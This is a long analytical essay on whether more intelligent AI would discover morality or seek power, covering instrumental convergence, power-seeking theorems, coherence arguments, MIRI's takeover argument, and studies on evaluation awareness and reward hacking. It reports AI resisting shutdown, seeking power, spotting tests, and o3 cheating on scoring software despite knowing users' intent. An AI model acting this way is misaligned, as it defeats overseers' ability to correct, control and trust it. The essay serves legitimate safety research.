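Häggström's main argument works for an AI with a goal definite enough to judge other goals by. Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* that Bostrom also appeals to overwhelming and stable final goals when he answers objections to the orthogonality thesis. This is a legitimate way to defend a claim about which AI systems could exist, but it doesn't show that the systems people build will have such goals.

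Developers train current language models rather than writing a final goal into them. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to rewarded behaviour, and the result may be several tendencies that sometimes conflict. Suppose a model has learned to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a user tells it to do something harmful. If neither tendency is its final goal, the model can't settle the conflict by working out which choice best serves such a goal. It has to weigh the two tendencies against each other, which looks more like the reflection Müller and Cannon describe than a search for the best means to a fixed end.

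Bostrom says that people let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake later. Häggström treats this flexibility as a sign that we are confused about what we want. For him, the nearest human equivalent of a single-minded AI is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. He may be right that some AIs would be like this, but if human flexibility comes from confusion, an AI that learned from human writing could easily be confused as well, and his argument doesn't show that such an AI would keep its goals.

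This supports the hopeful prediction less than it seems to. An AI with unsettled goals might become kinder by reflecting on them, but it might also become less kind. If its tendency to finish tasks is stronger than its tendency to avoid harm, reflection could lead it to discard the weaker tendency as an inconsistency. "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" is one of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon hoped a general intelligence would have, and an AI could act on it without becoming any more moral.

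Häggström, crediting Armstrong, usefully pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they can end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be an intermediate number of end points, with the AI's initial goals determining which one it reaches. Designers would then have to work out which end points are acceptable and give the AI initial goals that lead to one of them. Greater intelligence might make the AI reach an end point sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily change which one it reaches.

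### Would true morality favour our survival?

Even an AI that discovered the true morality and acted on it might be dangerous to us. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure minus suffering. Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence*, as Häggström explains. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the AI would dismantle them too.

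Müller and Cannon also accept that there are arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse this view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They add that such an outcome could hardly be called a "risk". Most people facing extinction would probably still call it one, and a prediction that the AI will be moral can't reassure someone who wants humanity to survive unless they also know what morality requires.

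If we could still choose the AI's values, Bostrom suggested, we could compromise by having it convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way for people and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be full of pleasure, and we would lose very little. But according to the Tall Order, a sufficiently intelligent AI is compelled to do what is right, and if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, sparing a galaxy would be wrong because it would sacrifice an enormous amount of pleasure. The AI would keep to the compromise only if its designers could give it values that differ from the true morality, in which case its intelligence would not guarantee that it was moral.

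## Would it realise that survival and power serve its goals?

An AI could become dangerous by working out what would help it achieve the goals it already has, even if it discovers nothing about morality. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

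The robot needs much more than skill with a coffee machine to draw this seemingly trivial inference. It has to plan across domains, because a planner that considers only routes to the kitchen will never connect fetching coffee with switches and people's intentions. It also has to represent its own situation, as in Yudkowsky's off-switch case. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an AI that can also model its programmers as having beliefs and goals might by default start looking for ways to make them decide not to shut it down.

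The robot must also care about results far enough in the future for a shutdown to affect them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve her chess. Concern for the distant future is part of an agent's goal and doesn't follow from intelligence, so even a brilliant agent could have a goal that expires in a minute.

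### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests the thesis mathematically. It treats a highly intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy, a rule for acting that earns the most reward possible in its environment. This assumes the agent has all the access, ability and attention it could need, so the remaining question is whether survival and power serve most goals.

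Suppose a robot can enter a cupboard, where its owner switches it off for good, or a kitchen, where it can spend the rest of its time making coffee, soup or bread. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are in the kitchen, so the kitchen has a 3/4 probability of being the better choice.

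The figure changes if the goals arise in some other way. In this table, random values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How the robot's goals arise | Chance that the kitchen is best |
|---|---|
| Four independent values | 75% |
| Independent values, with 30 things to make in the kitchen | 97% |
| It cares only about its very next step | 50% |
| It values coffee, soup and bread equally | 50% |
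| Training adds 0.5 to the value of being off | 27% |
| It wants only to be off | 0% |

The figure is 27% because being off is now worth between 0.5 and 1.5. Half the time it is worth more than 1, which no kitchen outcome can match. In the other half, at least one of the three kitchen outcomes beats it about 53% of the time. A modest push from training is therefore enough to reverse the prediction, if the training works.

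Turner and colleagues prove their theorems without assuming that values are independent. They take any set of values and count the ways of swapping them between outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the robot's four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value is in the kitchen. More generally, if the possible futures behind one option include a relabelled copy of those behind another, at least as many swaps favour the first option as the second. Many models represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so "most" goals, counted in this way, favour staying on.

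They also define the power of a state s as an average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the starting state, because the agent can't influence it. E averages over the possible goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. With the values in the table's first row, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value, and the kitchen has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random values.

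An agent won't always do best by moving to the state with more power. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because seeking power can be a detour.

The step from avoiding shutdown to harming people is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they leave extending the theory from optimal policies to the ones that real systems learn for later work.

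### From useful to catastrophic

Power might be useful to an agent that never seeks it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which reworks his earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** Some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
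- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in one sentence, with the word "implying". Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause human extinction needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal argument nor Turner and colleagues' theorems establish it.

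One of his three objections to the theorems is that they mainly concern shutdown, and an AI's resistance to shutdown is catastrophic only if the AI is already doing something catastrophic. "Power" in the theorems is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want that ability in order to save the whales.

Another objection uses Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. In our example, the owner could replace the off state in the cupboard with nine states in which the robot counts different animals. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in the cupboard, so a robot with random values will prefer the cupboard with probability 3/4, and the danger is gone. If this seems too easy, it is presumably because a sophisticated robot would see that counting sheep and counting goats are much the same. But then we can't predict much from the number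 of outcomes, and the original argument that the robot would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the values it would have if we swapped them between outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have turned out that way, and listing more crimes doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. The same may be true of an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training.

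This changes the question from how many possible goals favour power to which goals training produces. Thorstad is optimistic about that, partly because of an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He asked it whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what people would want, which most critics of Loosemore would have granted. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do while working towards such a goal on its own.

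### What follows from random goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has randomly chosen desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other.

This is consistent with the figure of 3/4, because the robot has another choice to make in the kitchen. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With four prizes, waiting is better unless today's prize is the best of the four, so she waits with probability 3/4.

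He finds that random desires produce three biases:

- **Less left to chance:** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- **More choices later:** She is more likely to choose options that may lead to further choices.
- **Keeping her desires:** In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between two prizes, and if she changes them, she will certainly take the first prize. She might care about the change itself, so there are three results to compare. If their values are independent, the best one involves keeping her desires two times out of three.

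He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but otherwise lets her choose again. Other things being equal, if Sia commits to a plan in advance, she is more likely to play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

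Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default. He adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it gives us little reason to expect an AI to let people change its goals. The AI, like Häggström's paperclip maker, would judge the change by the goals it had beforehand.

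Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we have to say more likely than what. He argues that it is best to compare the action with a specific alternative. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal, but this isn't very alarming, because an AI will seldom have only those two options. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be alarming, but it doesn't promote every goal. For example, if someone wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more useful to them than one dollar.

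Sharadin also considers the view that promoting a goal means making the world fit it better, and thinks that this doesn't support the argument either. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives us no reason to be scared. His point works well for goals that an agent can complete with few resources. It doesn't work for a goal such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, because there are always more digits. Sharadin can rightly reply that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligence's goals will be like this, but nobody has shown that they won't be either.

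### When power is worth having whatever you want

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the part of the thesis he considers true. He imagines an agent that assigns random values to a finite set of outcomes and picks whichever option gives it the highest value on average. He makes only weak assumptions about how the values arise: no outcome gets special treatment, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

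In Tarsney's framework, an agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one position offers every option another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same results as if it had died.

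Gallow wouldn't accept this last step in general, because he allows an agent to care about the choice itself. Sia might prefer being off to being on and idle, even if everything else were the same. Tarsney admits that his comparison is somewhat idealised. The idealisation is reasonable for a robot that cares only about coffee, but not for one whose designers have made it value obeying a shutdown order.

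Most real choices open up some options and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

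| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

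Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may have limited use for prediction. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise average value would find such power very attractive, unless pursuing it meant giving up too much or they expected to do very well without it. We may be able to predict little from the thesis in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power.

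If this is right, intelligence matters both because it helps an AI see what is useful and because it changes what the AI can get. A weak AI and a strong one might both know that controlling every power station would help them, but only the strong one could expect to succeed in taking control.

Tarsney also explains why power for one agent needn't mean less for others. If friends ordering pizza are so deferential that each could get any topping just by suggesting it, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney responds to Gallow's point about what is likely by noting that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals, so he isn't offering 50% as an estimate.

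A few of the results pass all these tests. An agent that maximises average value is never worse off for gaining an option if doing so requires no sacrifice. If its goals are random, it will tend to prefer actions that leave it more options and, in many simple cases, to keep its goals. It will also usually want near-absolute power if it can get it with little sacrifice. We can't infer from these results how likely a trained AI is to seek power over humanity, because developers don't pick its goals at random.

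### Does intelligence make an agent coherent?

Gallow and Tarsney assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the act with the highest total. A common argument is that a sufficiently intelligent agent must behave like this, because otherwise a clever trader could make it lose money for certain.

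We can turn an example of Grace's into such a trick, known as a money pump. An AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It has an apple, and will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one that it prefers. A trader sells it a pear for the apple and $1, then a banana for the pear and $1, then the original apple for the banana and $1. The AI now has the same apple and $3 less, and the trader can start again.

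The next step in the argument is that training or competition would penalise such losses until the preferences behind them disappeared. Tarsney is sceptical of this step, as are Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley. Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025) that even if an AI will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will maximise expected utility. Thornley objects in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people usually cite for the argument don't prove it, and that an agent can avoid certain losses without having a complete set of preferences.

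For example, suppose an AI planning a holiday has no preference between Rome and Oslo, even if one of them is $10 cheaper. It holds a ticket to Rome and $10. It might swap both for a ticket to Oslo, and then swap that for a ticket to Rome without the $10, which would leave it worse off than when it started. But it can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would refuse the second swap. No single utility function describes its preferences, because Oslo would have to be exactly as good as Rome both with and without the $10.

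Defenders of the argument can reply that such an AI still misses opportunities. Suppose a coin toss will give it a ticket to either Rome or Oslo, and someone will then offer it the other ticket plus $10. If it has no preference and keeps whichever ticket it gets, it has an even chance of each city and no extra money. If it commits before the toss to accepting the swap, it has the same chances and gains $10. So an intelligent AI would have a reason to settle how it trades one city against the other.

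This is a good reply when an AI can foresee such offers and bind itself, but it doesn't show that every gap in the AI's preferences will close. An AI also loses nothing to a money pump that nobody operates, and it may foresee one and decline to trade.

Grace adds that an incoherent AI could try to correct itself and fail. The AI in the fruit example might notice that it treats oranges inconsistently and decide to value them the same as pears. It would still prefer apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so the trader could still take $3 from it each time round the cycle. She suspects that failed corrections like this are rarer than real improvements, but she isn't sure. Any pressure towards coherence has a finite strength, which researchers would need to measure.

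Coherence also isn't enough to make an AI dangerous, because an agent that prefers being off to everything else is coherent. Predicting that a coherent AI will seek power therefore requires an assumption about what it values.

### Weaker kinds of goal-directedness

A system can reliably bring about a result without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without maximising utility "pseudo-agents". Perfect maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so people and all real AIs are pseudo-agents to some degree. She imagines a range of thermostats, in which the simplest turns the heating on and off, a better one also opens windows, and one close to a perfect maximiser buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

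A household robot near the weak end might run on a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house very reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing in its rules would lead it to make itself more coherent. Grace thinks buyers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

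She also described a future in which most demand was for systems like GPT, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to change the world. That future looks less plausible now that companies are competing to build agents that carry out long projects by themselves. But her main point still holds, because an agent can finish a long project without being anything like the last thermostat.

### From long projects to a relentless agent

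MIRI thinks that long projects do lead to something like the last thermostat. *The Problem*, its essay on why it expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Plans keep going wrong in a large and surprising world, so to finish a long project, an AI needs to be both good at getting round obstacles and disposed to keep doing so.

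MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans immediately when something blocks them. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who tries to change its goal or switch it off. MIRI infers that a superintelligence with almost any unintended goal would try to take control of resources and eliminate its rivals.

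This argument has an advantage over the one from money pumps, because persistence does help with long projects. But the essay *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* objects to the move from an AI that completes such projects to goal-directed agents in general. "Diagnostic dilution" means replacing a specific premise with a vaguer one and then reasoning only from the vaguer one. For example, it would be a mistake to conclude that a new acquaintance probably has more than a million children because the number of children is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are greater than a million. That reasoning ignores the fact that the number is a count of someone's children.

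The essay applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums. Such an AI would look goal-directed, because it would deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and stick to a budget. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, goal-directed agents often try to eliminate threats. But if we imagine each step of building a stadium, eliminating threats isn't one of them. We reach the frightening conclusion only if we think about goal-directed agents in general and forget that this one is building a stadium.

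One commenter replied that ignoring a detail can mislead us badly only if the detail picks out an unusual case. If 99% of goal-directed agents are dangerous but half of the agents that complete long projects are safe, then agents that complete long projects can make up at most 2% of goal-directed agents (0.01 ÷ 0.5). The commenter thought this implausible, because agents that complete long projects are the standard example of goal-directed agents.

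The calculation is correct, but it assumes that we know what a typical goal-directed agent is like. The essay's author answered that the two groups come from different thought experiments, one in which we imagine useful things for AI to do and another in which we imagine agents with arbitrary goals. Useful agents could easily be a tiny fraction of all possible goal-directed agents and still make up nearly all the agents that anyone builds.

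Other commenters criticised the stadium example. One said that building a stadium has a completion date, whereas an AI told to run a stadium and maximise its income would have a use for the whole world economy. Another said that because people already know how to build stadiums, developers could divide the work between well-tested systems or train an AI in an accurate simulation, but that they couldn't do this for a task nobody understands. The author replied that even eliminating disease would consist mostly of recognisable science, negotiation and project management.

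The author allows that MIRI's conclusion could be defended in two ways. First, an AI that has to build stadiums while under attack would need to deal with threats, though it wouldn't necessarily treat instructions from its legitimate owners as one of them. Second, an AI that learns to be persistent in some ways might generalise from this and acquire the other traits of a relentless agent. The author thinks MIRI needs this second claim and should have argued for it, but doubts that it is true. The coding models of the time sometimes cheated on tests to make their programs pass, which suggests that they were trying to succeed. But the author had never seen them persuade users to accept easier specifications, which would have served the same goal.

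MIRI could reply that those models weren't capable enough to try this, or to get away with it. That may be true, but no observation of a weaker system could refute it. It is more useful to ask which obstacles an AI has learned to overcome in training. An AI managing the construction of a stadium is doing its job if it replaces a bankrupt supplier without being told to. If the city council then cancels the stadium, the same persistence might lead the AI to look for a way round the council, or it might have learned that a cancelled project is finished.

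## Do more able people and AI models realise more, and act on it?

The reply that today's AI isn't intelligent enough yet to realise something is more credible if ability already makes a difference. We can check this by comparing people of different ability, and AI models of different ability, to see which realise more and whether they act on it.

### Able people

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave university students problems on which people often depart from the textbook answer. They measured ability by scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Students with higher scores did better on some problems. For example, they were less likely to accept a bad argument because they agreed with its conclusion. One such argument is "All living things need water, roses need water, so roses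 are living things." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't rule out that things that aren't alive also need water.

On many other problems, ability made little or no difference. The more able students were about as likely as the rest to keep spending on something because they had already spent money on it, to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and to judge evidence by whether it supported their own side.

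Stanovich and West argue that to avoid a bias, people have to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and override their first intuition, and that ability helps mainly with the override. Suppose one student reads that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients, and another reads that 400 of the 600 die. Either student could easily see that the two descriptions are equivalent, but each has read only one, so nothing prompts the comparison. This supports treating attention and ability as separate assumptions. However, all the students had got into university, so we can't infer from the results what a much larger gap in ability would do.

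The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied whether moral expertise affects behaviour. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed roughly 200 ethicists, 200 other philosophers and 200 professors in other departments about matters such as voting, charity and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against what the professors actually did. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the issues.

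The study measured expertise in ethics rather than general intelligence, and all three groups were highly educated. It is still evidence against the idea that anyone who works out what is right will do it. An AI wouldn't be tempted by the taste of meat, as the professors may have been, but the goals its training gave it could compete with its moral conclusions in the same way.

### Do abler models have more consistent preferences?

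If intelligence makes agents coherent, as the argument from money pumps implies, more able models should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They measured ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

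The more able models had more consistent preferences. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse). In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The largest models also tended to follow their own rankings in free-form answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

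More able models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had flipped, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But they were also more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with a few exceptions, and their liking for other kinds of power didn't change with ability.

These are stated preferences about imaginary events, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the results don't show that current models resist changes to their values. They also found that more able models had more similar preferences, and suspect this is because their training data overlapped. If so, the models may be consistent partly because they absorbed similar views from human writing, and a system with a different training history might not become consistent in the same way.

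Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked instead at whether a model's mistakes are consistent. They divided its error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". For example, suppose a parcel weighs 10 kg and three models each estimate its weight twice:

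| | Estimates (kg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Model B | 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Model C | 9.9 and 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues compare errors like Model A's to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and errors like Model B's to industrial accidents. They gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at most of them. When the models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the share was also larger in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, even though both were about equally accurate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

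The effect of ability was less clear. Using size as a rough measure of ability, they found that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

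*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, argued that the paper's results on model size were mixed at best. In another family of models, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objected that the measure doesn't account for how large the errors are. One model can be as "incoherent" as another but far more accurate, and a superintelligence that almost always got what it wanted could count as highly incoherent if its rare failures were random. One of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had studied only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next.

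Hägele and colleagues also argue that optimisers are a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replied, using an answer from Claude, that systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, and developers built those by training them to write it. He is right that we can learn little from this argument about systems that companies work hard to make effective.

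The two studies are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still go wrong in a different way each time. But this variation makes "it will realise X" a less definite prediction, since a model may reach a conclusion in one attempt and miss it in the next. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging can't, however, correct an action that an AI has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

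### Does more reasoning lead to cooperation?

Whether an AI will realise that cooperation benefits it depends on the situation and on how the AI thinks about it. In *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on situations in which another agent can predict your choice or reasons much as you do. Some questions had uncontroversial answers and measured ability, while others covered points on which decision theorists disagree. More capable models tended to look more favourably on treating one's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, a view that favours cooperating with a copy of oneself. These models are now old, and the test measured what they endorsed rather than what they would do.

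In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play games for points. In one game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund. The fund doubles and all four share it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player does better by keeping them, whatever the others do. But the players end with 200 points each if everyone contributes, compared with 100 if nobody does.

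OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. Li and Shirado then compared models that answer directly with related models that reason at length, in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to the common fund |
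|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasons) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasons) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasons) | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, but by very different amounts. Claude kept cooperating almost all the time, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning at length. So we can't predict how often a model will cooperate just from whether it reasons.

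Over ten rounds of the common-fund game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four players using o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

We can't conclude that o1 failed to see the benefits of cooperation. Li and Shirado told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but didn't say how many rounds they would play or tell them to earn as many points as possible. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", so the model had assumed a goal that wasn't in its instructions. Reasoning helped it find a good means to that goal, but a model whose goal was a high total for the group could use the same reasoning to contribute.

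These results are consistent with those of Oesterheld and colleagues. The players didn't know whether their partners were copies of themselves, so even a model that favours cooperating with copies might have kept its points.

### Can models tell when they are in a test?

There is better evidence that ability helps models recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from ordinary use, and asked models to judge which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini's score means that, given one random example from a test and one from ordinary use, it had an 83% chance of rating the test example as more likely to be a test.

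In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models, the largest with about 250 times as many parameters as the smallest. Tests and ordinary use were easier to tell apart from this activity in the larger models. Some developers' system cards, which report on a model's safety tests, also describe signs that a model suspected it was being tested.

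Needham and colleagues asked the models whether they were in a test, which measures their ability to tell but not whether they would have wondered without being asked. A signal in a model's internal activity shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Signs that appear while a model is working on something else are better evidence that it is paying attention to whether it is in a test. None of these methods shows what a model will do once it thinks it is in a test, or whether it will be right about that.

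### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

Loosemore expected an intelligent AI to notice when its actions weren't what people meant. Critics replied that it might know and not care. Experiments on "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, give some evidence about this.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes many cases of reward hacking by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. o3 instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, it consistently defended its shortcuts as what the user wanted.

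An older AI that cheated in a boat-racing game couldn't have known it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what people intended. o3 could explain what was wrong with its plan but made the plan anyway. Greater ability here brought the understanding that Loosemore expected, but not the behaviour he expected.

Perhaps o3 saw the problem only once METR raised it. METR added various instructions to another task to make the intention clear from the start, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research. Failing to notice the problem is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which any trick was allowed.

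We also can't conclude that o3 valued a high score and calculated that cheating was the best way to get one. It received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR suggests that it had learned to cheat in training and continued to do so in the tests. How often it cheated also depended on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, possibly because it could read all of the scoring software in the second set.

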